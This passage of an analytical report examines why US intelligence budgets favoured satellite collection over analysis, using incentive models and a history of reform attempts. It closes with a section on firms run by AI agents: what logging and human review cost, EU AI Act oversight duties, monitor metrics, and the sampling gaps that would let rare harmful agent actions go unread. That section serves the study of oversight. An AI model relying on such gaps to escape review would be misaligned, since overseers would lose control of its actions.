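| C₁₂ | How much each hour on one task adds to the cost of the next hour on the other | $0.50 |
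| r | How strongly the worker dislikes risk | 1 |
| σ² | Variance of the luck in the image count | 4 |

An extra hour of collection is worth $10, but it tires the worker enough to cut analysis by half an hour (C₁₂/C₂₂), which costs the employer $6. The numerator is therefore $4. The denominator is 1 + 1 × 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 4, so the best reward is $1.

The next table adds the assumption that on a flat salary the worker would spend four hours on each task. People do some work without a bonus, and the model depends on that.

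| Reward rate (α) | Hours of collection | Hours of analysis | Employer and worker's joint gain over a flat salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
| $1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | +$2.67 |
| $2 | 6.7 | 2.7 | $0 |
| $3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | −$8.00 |

An employer who forgot about analysis would choose a rate of $2, because without the C₁₂ terms the formula reduces to 10/(1 + 4). At that rate the worker puts in more than nine hours a day and the image count rises by two-thirds, but the whole gain disappears.

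If an hour of analysis were worth $20, the best reward for collection would be zero, even if the image count were perfectly accurate. Above $20, the formula gives a negative rate, so the employer should charge the worker for collecting. But the worker could avoid the charge by holding back images, so in practice the best reward is still zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home contractor. A homeowner can easily see whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and each hour spent on speed is an hour taken from care, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

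They also found that an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another. The government already does some of this. The NRO paid its contractors more profit the longer a satellite worked, while analysts earn salaries. Separate jobs protect the analysts' attention but not their budget, because someone above both groups still has to divide the money, and that person has a count of what collection produces but no count for analysis.

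Firms seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on whether electronics companies used their own sales staff or independent representatives. The best predictor of using their own staff was difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold. But this evidence is about pay, and budgets are set differently. Congress doesn't follow a fixed formula and, unlike the employer in the model, doesn't know the value of an extra hour of either task.

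Some economists also doubt that rewarding measured work always harms unmeasured work. *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (Klein, 2012) describes a paper in which Omar Al-Ubaydli and three colleagues argue that paying by the piece signals that the employer is good at monitoring in general. Workers may then also try harder on tasks that are hard to measure. The effect is probably weak in intelligence, where everyone knows how hard it is to check a judgment about a foreign government's intentions.

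### What the NRO reported to Congress

Holmström later summed up the practical lesson as "Don't incentivize competing tasks" in an MIT Sloan article. He thought weak rewards, or none, might be best where a task is hard to measure. For an intelligence program, the equivalent of a reward is the extra money it can expect for better numbers. Holmström's advice would be to tie funding only loosely to those numbers wherever collection and analysis compete for the same budget.

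The National Reconnaissance Office's *FY2009 Congressional Budget Justification* (2008) told Congress that the whole intelligence community was moving to a "complete performance budget" by 2010. It called the cost, schedule and performance of the agency's purchases "key metrics of NRO success" and reported the percentage of time that each satellite was available for work. Censors removed most of the results, so outsiders can see what the NRO measured but seldom how well it did.

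These measures describe machines and contracts rather than numbers of images, which is reasonable for an agency whose job is to buy and run satellites. One of them, which the NRO calls functional availability, is the probability that a group of satellites will be able to do a particular mission at a given future date. The agency based all its planning for new and replacement satellites on this measure, so it led directly to purchases.

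Suppose a mission needs three working satellites, four are in orbit, and each has an 80 percent chance of still working in two years. The chance that at least three will be working is 82 percent. A fifth satellite raises it to 94 percent. A manager who wants ten more analysts has no calculation like this to show Congress. Such calculations didn't guarantee funding, though. The NRO complained that it couldn't afford the best schedule for buying and launching satellites.

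OMB also graded programs with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool, and it rated the NRO's communications and advanced technology programs "moderately effective". The reviewers wanted the communications budget request to link the money more clearly to performance, and they wanted the advanced technology program to have a more structured way to record what customers thought. The NRO evidently had firmer procedures for tracking its contracts than for learning whether its new technology was useful.

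Later requests were similar. For 2013 the NRO claimed an "88 percent reduction in collection-to-analyst dissemination timelines", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A picture that once took ten hours to reach an analyst would then take a little over one. Faster delivery helps analysts, but the figure doesn't measure what anyone concluded from the data. The same figure appears in the request for 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Redacted Budget Book Provides a Peek at the NRO*. The NRO's director, Betty Sapp, also told a hearing in March 2013 that all the major purchasing programs were "green", meaning that they met or beat their goals for performance, cost and schedule.

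The 2013 budget request cut funding for the NRO's inspector general by 37 percent. The most valuable thing an inspector general does may be to prevent fraud, and prevented fraud is about as hard to count as a good judgment. One cut is weak evidence, and the NRO said it could manage with less, though it warned against further sharp reductions.

Officials tried to tie money more closely to things they could measure, which is the opposite of what the model recommends, at least in form. It is much less clear that the scores affected funding, since the public record doesn't show a single program that gained or lost funds because of its score.

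### "We lacked the data"

After a failure, agency leaders can say that they lacked the data or that their analysts misread it. Saying they lacked the data lets them avoid blaming colleagues and propose a remedy with a price, a contractor and a delivery date. If analysts misread the data, the remedy is better thinking, which is hard to buy or demonstrate.

This would help explain why, as OMB found in 1971, criticism of reports led to demands for more collection, and hardly anyone asked whether reducing uncertainty further was worth the cost. The failures OMB cited included those over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and North Vietnam's use of the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville to move supplies. OMB blamed them on a reluctance to consider unpleasant possibilities, yet the agencies expected large new collection systems to start work in 1971. The timing fits OMB's argument but doesn't prove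 it, because the agencies had probably ordered many of those systems before the failures.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are a better case to examine, because the main diagnosis of the intelligence failure and some of the later spending are public. The American agencies did not know about the tests in advance. Senator Richard Shelby called this "a colossal failure". Phyllis Oakley, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, told a reporter, "We were all wrong", according to the Congressional Research Service.

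Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the failure for the Director of Central Intelligence. *A Wake-up for the CIA*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from that June, reports that he found overworked analysts swamped with satellite data. Analysts and policymakers had also assumed India wouldn't test again, so they missed the importance of a new government that had promised to deploy nuclear weapons. Jeremiah wanted the CIA to have more and better analysts and to ask outside experts for alternative views. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), analysts' tendency to discount foreign decisions that seem irrational is a persistent problem.

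An official could truthfully have said that the agencies lacked data because they hadn't increased collection on India. But they hadn't increased it because they didn't expect a test. A poor starting assumption also makes the data they do collect look weaker than it is.

Suppose a satellite photographs activity that is ten times as likely if India is preparing a test as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by ten. An analyst who had put the chance of a test at 30 percent moves to 81 percent and warns of a test. An analyst who had put it at 1 percent moves to about 9 percent and probably doesn't. The second analyst would need three independent photographs of this strength to reach 91 percent. To outsiders, a failure to warn caused by analysts' skepticism looks like one caused by too few photographs.

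Collection had its own faults. Jeremiah also wanted the agencies to realign their priorities so that the most important questions about countries like India could compete with the "rogue states", which they watched on every topic. That mostly means redirecting existing sensors. The agencies had also missed India's first test, in 1974. The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) blamed the low priority that collectors gave India's nuclear program and poor communication between analysts and collectors.

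The largest known spending after the 1998 diagnosis went to the Future Imagery Architecture's satellites, while the systems for using their images remained underfunded. Outsiders can't tell whether the CIA got the analysts Jeremiah wanted.

This supports only part of OMB's claim. The diagnosis mainly blamed judgment and overwork, but the big sums went to satellites. Officials must have been planning those satellites well before the tests, though, so the failure didn't cause the purchase. The program's funding was also frozen in 1998 because Congress first wanted a plan for using the pictures, which is the opposite of answering criticism with more collection.

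### Requests without a price

Most departments pay nothing for the intelligence they use. Witnesses told the Aspin-Brown commission that it was a "free good", and the commission concluded in *The Cost of Intelligence* that users' appetite was therefore "essentially insatiable and undisciplined". Its examples of such intelligence were a map for the State Department, an economic report for the Treasury and images for aiming Air Force cruise missiles. Users who appeared before the commission admitted they would ask for less if they had to pay from their own budgets.

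Officials can request both satellite images and analysts' reports for free, so it isn't obvious why free requests would favor collection. One reason is that a zero price distorts demand most for the products that cost the most to produce. Suppose an official values the first image of a site at $1,000 and each further image at $100 less, and values short written reports the same way. An image costs $550 to produce and a report costs $150.

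| | Requests if the official pays | Requests if free | Cost of the extra requests | Value of the extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5 | 10 | $2,750 | $1,500 |
| Reports | 9 | 10 | $150 | $100 |

The government wastes $1,250 on images and $50 on reports, although the official wanted both equally.

The example makes free intelligence look worse than it often is. Once a satellite is in orbit, another picture costs very little until the satellite's schedule is full, and a report costs no more to share with a hundred officials than with one. A price of zero may then be about right. The problem arises when officials count the requests that satellites couldn't fill and treat the total as a reason to buy another satellite.

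A declassified National Reconnaissance Office planning document lists "Collection Satisfaction" as a performance measure, presumably the share of requests that the satellites filled. If they fill 800 of 1,000 requests, the score is 80 percent. If users then send 1,600 requests because they aren't charged for them, the score falls to 50 percent even though the satellites do the same work. This was an internal plan, and Congress may never have seen the measure. But the NRO told Congress that its 2009 budget request supported documented user requirements, and that it replaced and modernized satellites in response to requirements its partners had approved.

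An excess of requests is much harder to see in analysis, because an overloaded team can answer them all with shorter, shallower reports and leave none unfilled. OMB wrote in 1971 that users had no reason to set priorities because intelligence was free, and that the quality of the reports suffered.

The users could still face a limit if someone above them knew how much intelligence was enough. Congress had in effect asked the commission how much was enough when it asked whether spending on collection and analysis was "seriously at variance with United States needs", but the commission looked for a standard and couldn't find one.

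Some people suggested funding whatever the military's plans required, which at the time meant being able to fight two major regional wars. But the President and other civilian officials also need intelligence that has little to do with fighting, and military demand has no natural ceiling, because commanders who want to know where the enemy is at all times can always use more sensors and faster delivery. Tying spending to the foreign threat was no better, since collectors who lose one target can usually move to another. The commission concluded that a precise standard would be too simple and perhaps unwise.

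Secretaries of Defense mostly set the total intelligence budget by starting from the previous year's figure. They then considered whether overall defense spending was rising or falling, looked at new intelligence projects, and settled on a somewhat generous number. This helps explain why intelligence spending grew 80 percent in real terms between 1980 and 1996 while the rest of the defense budget shrank by 4 percent. A budget that grows about 4 percent a year faster than the rest is enough to produce that gap over 16 years.

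The defense budget did impose some discipline. The Pentagon had a process for weighing intelligence for military operations against its other spending, so requests that were free to a general still competed with tanks and training at a higher level. That process limited total spending on this intelligence, but it gave nobody a reason to move money from sensors to analysts.

The commission finally tried judging programs one by one. Its staff sorted the whole budget into seven areas. Analysis was one, and each kind of collection, together with its processing, was a separate area. The staff asked what each program contributed and whether it duplicated others. The commission called the results "necessarily subjective judgments". It thought the budget could be cut without harming national security, but that it wasn't in a position to say where to cut.

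## Attempts to move money toward analysis

In *Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community* (1971), the directive that followed OMB's review, President Nixon told his officials that most of the intelligence budget went to collection and that "it is here that savings must be sought". Twenty-five years later, the Aspin-Brown commission declined to say where to cut.

### Nixon's directive

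Nixon was vaguer about analysis. He thought it "desirable" that analysis should get more resources, but he named no sum. He also asked officials to consider letting analysts earn high salaries without becoming supervisors, which would address a weakness OMB had identified in the career. By contrast, he told OMB, the Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to propose specific reductions in the next year's budget. He expected the total budget to come under pressure, so his instructions did not guarantee that money saved on sensors would go to analysis.

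Most of the directive was about who should advise whom. The Director of Central Intelligence was to leave the daily running of the CIA to his deputy, prepare a single budget covering every agency, and chair a new committee on resources. These changes were meant to address the rivalry OMB had described, since one official would at last compare all the programs. Nixon did not change the management of the NRO, which bought the most expensive sensors.

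Nixon also weakened a proposal from his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. According to *Intelligence Reorganization*, a White House memorandum written for Nixon, its members unanimously wanted the people who used intelligence to dominate the United States Intelligence Board in place of the collectors. Nixon kept the Intelligence Board mainly for intelligence officials and put the senior users on a separate National Security Council committee under his adviser Henry Kissinger.

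The new arrangement disappointed almost immediately. *The Recent Past, 1971-1975*, a history from the Senate's Church Committee, gives two reasons. Nixon didn't ask Congress for a law, so the Director still had no real authority over other departments' money. And Richard Helms, the Director, didn't make his own recommendations for dividing the budget. He sent the President whatever the agencies had agreed on among themselves, the kind of compromise Nixon had said was unacceptable. Helms's new staff for community matters lost half its planned positions before it started work, and all its members came from the CIA.

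The changes that survived were mostly new offices. The CIA's own retrospective, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, lists a deputy for community affairs, an assistant secretary of defense for intelligence, a merger of the armed services' code-breaking units under the NSA, a single mapping agency and the staff that Helms had kept small. It credits the review with a lasting change in expectations, because every later Director had to oversee the preparation of the whole community's budget. That was a real achievement, but it did not necessarily change the share of the budget that went to analysis.

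James Schlesinger, who had led the review, became Director in February 1973 and stayed until July. He cut the CIA's staff by 7 percent, mostly on the side that ran secret operations. But he also thought the analytic side was too big, because its size made it harder for analysts to deal with policymakers, so he evidently didn't think more analysts would fix weak analysis.

### Asking what collection was worth

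The users' committee had the most promising job of the 1970s reforms, which was to tell the agencies which intelligence was useful. It did little, according to Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026). Kissinger convened it in December 1971, and a second meeting planned for the following November never took place. By late 1973 its working group had sent him six requests for action and received no formal reply to any. President Ford abolished the committee in February 1976.

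Kissinger was busy, but the agencies also disliked the idea. When a Treasury official suggested that the working group recommend changes in how the agencies were organized, a member of the Director's staff objected that shoppers may comment on a supermarket's meat but shouldn't tell farmers how to feed the poultry. Neither side had a strong reason to keep the committee going, since users got intelligence for free and producers preferred to be left alone.

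William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger, tried something closer to an audit. In 1973 he drew up a list of Key Intelligence Questions, the ones policymakers most needed answered. For each question, the agencies would record what they knew, what was missing, which sensors might supply it, and what resources they meant to spend. A year later, senior officers responsible for each region or subject would report what the agencies had learned and at what cost. Colby wrote to Kissinger that separating decisions about money from the substance of the work was a fundamental obstacle to better intelligence.

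If it had worked, this would have given analysis the kind of evidence it usually lacked. A Director could have shown, for instance, that an expensive sensor had helped answer none of the questions it was supposed to answer. After a briefing at the Defense Intelligence Agency in March 1974, a member of Colby's staff wrote that its collection division had "an almost paranoiac fear" that the results would single out weak collection systems for cuts. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that judging programs only by what they did for top policymakers could harm intelligence for the armed forces. His concern was reasonable, since a radar that helps a ship's captain may never answer a question from the White House.

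The process had other faults. Officials kept proposing additions to the list, which reached 72 questions, more than Colby's staff thought they could evaluate. The officers in charge said they couldn't rate the value of collection systems because that was a job for the analysts who worked with the raw data. The Pentagon's intelligence chief complained that these officers were evaluating their own work, though Colby's deputy for the program denied it. A paper from Colby's own staff argued that intelligence funding had no link to intelligence needs, and that nobody on the collection side could review everything the agencies collected.

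The Church Committee's history concludes that the agencies went on setting their own priorities, with the NSA a partial exception. It calls the belief that a leader can impose control from above without changing an organization's internal incentives "ill-founded". Colby could ask an agency what a sensor had contributed, but an agency that admitted it had contributed little stood to lose the sensor and gain nothing.

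### Charging the users

The Aspin-Brown commission looked at the incentives of users, who paid nothing for intelligence. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, it rejected letting the agencies charge for their work. It had no good way to price a photograph or an assessment. It also asked what an agency should do with vital information for a department that hadn't requested it or had used up its year's allowance. And someone would have to keep the accounts and decide whether to cut off departments that didn't pay. The commission thought these difficulties far outweighed the benefit of more careful requests.

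I think the second objection is the most serious, because warnings matter most to people who don't know they need them. The objection about pricing is less convincing. Government agencies put internal prices on many things that have no market, and a rough price might still have discouraged the least useful requests.

The commission didn't discuss whether charging would have helped analysis, and charging might have hurt it. If the written report in the earlier example, which cost $150 to produce, were worth $30 to each of ten departments, its total value would be $300, so the government should produce it. But no department would pay $150 for it, and each would hope that another bought it first. The same can happen with a photograph, though a picture taken to aim one missile has an obvious buyer. A price would probably have reduced waste on images, where the waste was largest, but made it harder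 to pay for broad assessments that many officials read and nobody in particular ordered.

### A market in collection money

That same year, the staff of the House Intelligence Committee proposed a payment scheme that avoided most of these objections. Users would spend their allowance on future collection systems rather than on individual reports or pictures. Once a system was running, the Director could still use it in an emergency for someone who hadn't helped pay for it.

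The government would give "chits", representing money for new collection, to users including military commands, the armed services, civilian departments and the analysts at DIA and the CIA. Program managers would have to sell their systems to these users. If enough users put their chits behind a proposed satellite, the government would build it. If a cheaper aircraft could do the job, the users would keep the savings. An independent staff would check the managers' claims about cost and technical risk. The government could reserve some chits for long-term problems that no user considered urgent.

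The chit proposal addressed the complaint that each stovepipe set its own budget and judged its own results. It also gave analysts a vote on what to collect, which they had never had. The staff expected quarrels over who got how many chits, and worried that salesmanship might count for as much as expertise. Users would also have to learn far more about sensors than most of them knew.

The market was flawed as a way to move money toward analysis, because users could spend their chits only on collection and would spend any savings on more of it. Money would reach analysts only if someone outside the market first reduced the total users could spend, which the staff also wanted to do. The chits wouldn't cover existing "baseline" systems either, although the staff wanted to review those every year. If nine-tenths of collection spending counted as baseline, users would decide how to spend only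 the remaining tenth.

The staff's idea of "seed money" had the same limit. Cheap ways of filling gaps tended to lose out to large programs, so groups of analysts who studied a particular problem would get small funds to spend on them. This could have made collection much more useful to the analysts, but it would not have paid for hiring more of them.

A less striking recommendation in the same study addressed the problem directly. The staff wanted the budget sorted into collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and infrastructure, with the Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense setting a target percentage for each. Over several years, the targets would make the budget less "collection-heavy." They would have forced the two officials to state a split and defend it, though percentages are a crude tool because, as the bottleneck model showed, the right split changes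 with the price of satellites.

The staff labeled the market a finding for further study and never formally recommended it. Congress passed some changes for fiscal year 1997, which *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* (Best, 2004) describes as organizational adjustments whose results "were not far-reaching". By 2013 the national program's budget was sorted into broad categories, much as the staff had wanted. Collection got 48 percent that year, so the sorting evidently did little to shift money toward analysis.

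### The House bill of 2005

In June 2005 the House intelligence committee proposed a bill that would have cut satellite programs and spent more on people. SpaceDaily's *US Panel Seeks To Shift Spy Money From Satellite To Agents* (2005), which summarizes a New York Times report, quotes the committee's view that the administration's request was "weighted far too heavily toward expensive technical systems". The committee wanted to eliminate "redundant or unjustified" systems, spend more on training and supporting spies, and recruit more linguists in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Pashto. The amounts were secret.

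The timing was favorable because three months earlier the WMD Commission had complained that cost overruns on satellites took money from the rest of the intelligence budget. But the commission also pointed to aircraft as an alternative to satellites, and replacing one sensor with another would leave analysts no better off. The committee's plan would likewise have moved part of the satellite money to another kind of collection, human spies. The linguists were a clearer gain for the later stages, since translation is part of processing.

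The House passed the bill that month, but the Senate never passed its own version, and no intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2006 became law. An authorization act sets policy and spending limits, while separate appropriations acts provide the money, so the agencies could keep operating without an authorization act. The House committee could therefore describe a better balance in detail without affecting what the agencies received.

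Satellites did lose funding in those years, but the cuts came from the cancellations described earlier, which followed rising costs and technical trouble, not from the House bill.

### Hiring after September 2001

Hiring analysts worked better than any plan to transfer money. In November 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the CIA to increase its fully qualified analysts by 50 percent as soon as feasible. Anyone with the personnel records could check progress toward that target, and meeting it didn't require taking money from a satellite program, because the intelligence budget was growing fast.

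The same order called for 50 percent more officers in the CIA's operations directorate, which recruits human sources, so collection was to grow along with analysis. The agency's whole staff grew by about a quarter in the decade before 2013. Even if the CIA met Bush's target, analysts' share of its spending would have stayed about the same unless each analyst became more expensive. In its leaked budget request for 2013, the agency still planned to spend more than five times as much on collection as on analysis.

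The new analysts were still useful. The CIA had almost stopped hiring analysts in the mid-1990s, and an agency with 50 percent more analysts can cover countries it used to ignore. But after 2001 the number of analysts could grow a great deal while their share of the budget hardly changed.

### Reports that machines write

Software can add reading capacity without adding staff, so it appeals to an agency with a shrinking payroll. In 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun sending out some reports that machines produced with no human involvement.

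Some of NGA's work suits this well. If software counts the ships in a harbor, a specialist can recount them in a sample of the images to find out how often the software is wrong. A judgment that a hull belongs to a new submarine rather than one under repair is much harder to check, for the same reasons that analysts' work is hard to measure.

It can be hard to check whether a report meets the standards that American analysts now work to. Marchio lists nine, including describing how good the sources are, explaining uncertainty, separating information from assumptions, and considering alternatives. A checker can see within minutes whether a machine's draft contains a passage on each of these. But to learn whether a source supports a claim, the checker has to open the source, which is a good part of what the analyst used to do. Another standard is that judgments be accurate, and that can take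 years to establish. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence runs a program that evaluates finished reports, so the agencies could at least compare machine-written reports with those that people write.

In the bottleneck model, the agency had $100 million and paid $4 million to collect each batch of images and $1 million to analyze it. Software lowers the cost of analysis, but that cost now has to include the people who check the software's output.

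| Cost of analyzing and checking one batch | Batches collected and analyzed | Best share for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, people only | 20 | 20% |
| $750,000, with careful checking | 21 | 16% |
| $250,000, with light checking | 23.5 | 6% |

If the software is good enough that its work needs only light checking, the best budget gives analysis a smaller share than before. A falling share would then be a sign of progress, and critics who looked only at the share would misread it.

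An agency that expects to pay $250,000 a batch for analysis will set aside about $5.9 million. If careful checking turns out to be necessary and the true cost is $750,000, that money will cover fewer than eight of the more than 23 batches the agency has collected. Its old budget, without the software, covered 20. An agency that lets analysts go before it knows what checking costs is therefore making a poor bet, because it risks losing twelve batches to gain three or four.

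Someone also has to check the images that screening software rejects. Suppose an agency has ten specialists who can each examine 20 images a day, while satellites deliver 1,000. Without software, they see 200. Software that screens all 1,000 might flag 300 that seem to show a change, so the specialists can spend their time on 200 images that are much more likely to matter. But 100 flagged images still wait, and nobody knows what the software missed in the other 700. If the agency assigns one specialist to examine 20 rejected images every day, that specialist will have examined 1,000 of them in ten weeks. If one in a hundred contains something important, the specialist will have found about ten. This work takes up a tenth of the agency's specialists, and it is the easiest to cut because it may turn up nothing for weeks at a time.

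Automation therefore probably relieves the shortage of people who turn raw data into something usable. The shortage then becomes one of people who can decide whether a machine's report is right, and of analysts who can fit many more such reports into a judgment. Both jobs need experienced people, whom the agencies have usually trained by having them spend years doing the work that the software would now take over.

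### Budgets and organization charts

The table sets out what each attempt was meant to correct and what came of it.

| Attempt | What it was meant to correct | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon's directive, 1971 | Nobody in a position to compare all the agencies' programs | Committees, new posts and mergers |
| Colby's questions, from 1973 | No way to tell what collection was worth | More reporting, while agencies mostly kept their own priorities |
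| Charging users, 1996 | Requests that cost users nothing | Nothing, because the commission rejected it |
| Collection market, 1996 | Program managers setting their own budgets | Nothing, because it stayed an idea for study |
| House bill, 2005 | Satellites crowding out people | Nothing, because it didn't become law |
| Hiring order, 2004 | Too few analysts | A larger CIA staff, on both sides of the work |

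Only the hiring order clearly coincided with more money for analysts, and it came while the total budget was rising, so no one had to lose money. Growth probably helped imagery analysts too, since the program that pays for NGA more than doubled between 2004 and 2013. Earlier reformers had mostly worked with flat or falling budgets, so each analyst they added would have taken money from some program manager.

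The organizational changes had some value. A Director who prepares one budget for all the agencies can at least see how it is split between collection and analysis, and the 2004 law gave the office more power to change that split. But the split is secret for nearly every year, so there may have been a modest shift in either direction that the public can't see. There is no public record of anyone moving a known sum from collection to analysis in any of these attempts.

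## Why organizations run by AI agents might log more than people review

An organization in which AI agents do most of the work has to decide how much to log and how much people should review. Logs store what an agent did, said or was given, and human reviewers read logs or outputs to judge whether the work was acceptable. Intelligence agencies face a similar choice between collection and analysis, but satellites are expensive and logs cost almost nothing, so some of the incentives that lead agencies to favor collection may work differently in a firm.

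### What it costs to store a log and to read it

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time. Suppose a firm runs that many agents. All the other figures in this example are assumptions. Each agent takes 200 actions an hour, such as editing a file or running a command, and each action leaves 5 kilobytes of log, or about two pages of text. Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A reviewer costs $50 an hour and checks one action a minute, which is fast for two pages of text.

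Together the agents take 6 million actions an hour and write 30 gigabytes of logs, which cost 60 cents a month to store. Reading one hour's logs would take people 100,000 hours and cost $5 million. If people check only one action in a thousand, the firm needs 100 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 420 employees on 40-hour weeks.

| What the firm does | Cost for each hour the agents run | Cost per year |
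|---|---|---|
| Stores every log for six months | $3.60 | $31,500 |
| Has people check 0.1 percent of actions | $5,000 | $44 million |
| Has people check every action | $5 million | $44 billion |

The firm that checks one action in a thousand spends almost 1,400 times as much on reading logs as on storing them, yet 99.9 percent of its logs go unread. Critics of the intelligence budget compare spending on collection with spending on analysis, and by that measure the firm strongly favors review. The imbalance is therefore likely to be in how much people read, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a firm's spending on logs.

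The assumed 200 actions an hour is probably too high. Raj reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions that 30,000 agents made that month, each agent made about 45 an hour, and a 0.1 percent sample would need 23 reviewers on duty instead of 100. The ratio of storage cost to review cost wouldn't change, because both are proportional to the number of actions. Storage would cost as much as reviewing the sample only if each action left about 7 megabytes of log, which video of an agent's screen might reach but text wouldn't.

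At these prices, a planner who cared only about useful knowledge would also log everything. Storing one action for six months costs less than a millionth of a dollar. If one record in a million matters, and searchers can find it, storing them all is worth the cost when that record is worth more than 60 cents. So a firm that logs everything and reads little isn't necessarily making a mistake. Storage doesn't take money from reviewers either. The firm is mainly choosing between paying for review and paying for more agents or faster work.

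Which actions reviewers should read about depends on what the firm wants to learn. A random sample works well for estimating how often common faults occur. If 1 percent of actions are faulty, an hour's sample of 6,000 will usually contain between 45 and 75 faulty ones, which is enough to notice a rise to 2 percent. But if one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agents take 60 harmful actions an hour and the sample includes one about every 17 hours.

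Reviewers could instead concentrate on irreversible actions. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that about 0.8 percent of the tool calls in an Anthropic analysis from February 2026 appeared irreversible. Those calls came from agents in general use, so the rate may differ for a firm's internal agents. At 0.8 percent, the firm in the example would have 48,000 irreversible actions an hour, and checking them all would take 800 reviewers. Its 100 reviewers could check one in eight.

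### Logging and oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires both logs and human oversight. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and policing. The act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep those logs for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Article 14 requires that the systems be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

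| Duty | Who has it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Build a system that can log events (Article 12) | Provider | Whether the system produces logs |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The date of the oldest log |
| Build a system that people can oversee (Article 14) | Provider | Whether the tools exist, and perhaps whether they are any good |
| Assign people to oversee it (Article 26) | Deployer | Names, training and authority, but hardly how well they look |

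The act sets a minimum time for keeping logs but no minimum amount of review, with one exception. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. Otherwise, Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources". A firm short of money would probably keep logs for the required six months and no longer, and choose the cheapest interpretation of its oversight duty.

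But the act's logging rule, Article 12, covers only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, to a degree that suits the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system while they use it, so a firm that never looked at what its system did would be breaking the law. The act might not cover the agents in the cost example at all, because an AI company's own coding agents don't obviously belong to any of the high-risk groups.

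Requiring a fixed amount of review might not be a better rule. Anthropic has argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", according to a passage reproduced on jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki. Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of that friction. Still, a rule that required 100,000 reviewers would either stop the work or lead reviewers to approve everything without reading it.

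The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, including logging and oversight. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have EU safety rules. The delay probably matters more for oversight than for logging. Most firms would keep logs anyway because they are cheap and useful for fixing software, while a legal duty may be the main reason some firms pay for reviewers.

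Ordinary logs may not show that anyone oversaw the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, or from a person who was supposed to step in and didn't. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who checked a match, but only for remote identification systems. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analyzing every case in which a person overrides a system. That is good advice, but it responds to weak review with more logs, which somebody would also have to read.

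### Measuring coverage and measuring judgment

A record of overrides is also hard to interpret. If reviewers overrode none of 10,000 decisions, the system may have been right every time, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking. The EU AI Act only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much.

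Firms, like the agencies, publish what they can count. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures of how Anthropic supervises its agents: coverage (roughly, how much the monitoring systems capture), latency (how quickly they capture it) and escalation rate (how often they pass something on). Coverage was 100 percent for the monitor that screens actions before agents carry them out. These measures are sensible to track, but none of them shows whether the person who received an escalated case judged it correctly.

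Anthropic also reported that 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one July week went to safety work. It warned that this measure is imperfect because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. The measure is even worse for human review, which uses almost no computing, so a firm could double its reviewers and the figure would hardly change.

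In the two-task model from earlier in this report, rewarding the countable task draws effort away from the other one, and a firm that rewards its safety team for coverage should expect the same. But a firm can measure how well its reviewers catch bad actions, which an intelligence agency mostly can't, by planting some in the stream they read and counting how many they catch. Catching 150 of 200 would put the rate at about 75 percent, give or take 6 points. At a minute per planted action, the test takes a little over three hours of reviewers' time.

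Planted cases test reviewers only on the kinds of misbehavior that somebody thought to plant, and experienced reviewers may learn to recognize the planted cases. But a firm gets the results within days, whereas it may take years to learn whether an analyst was right about a foreign submarine. A firm that doesn't know how good its reviewers are has therefore usually chosen not to test them.

### Whether unread logs protect a firm

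An organization may have an incentive not to read its logs, because they could give it reason to think a system may pose a risk. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think so must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system.

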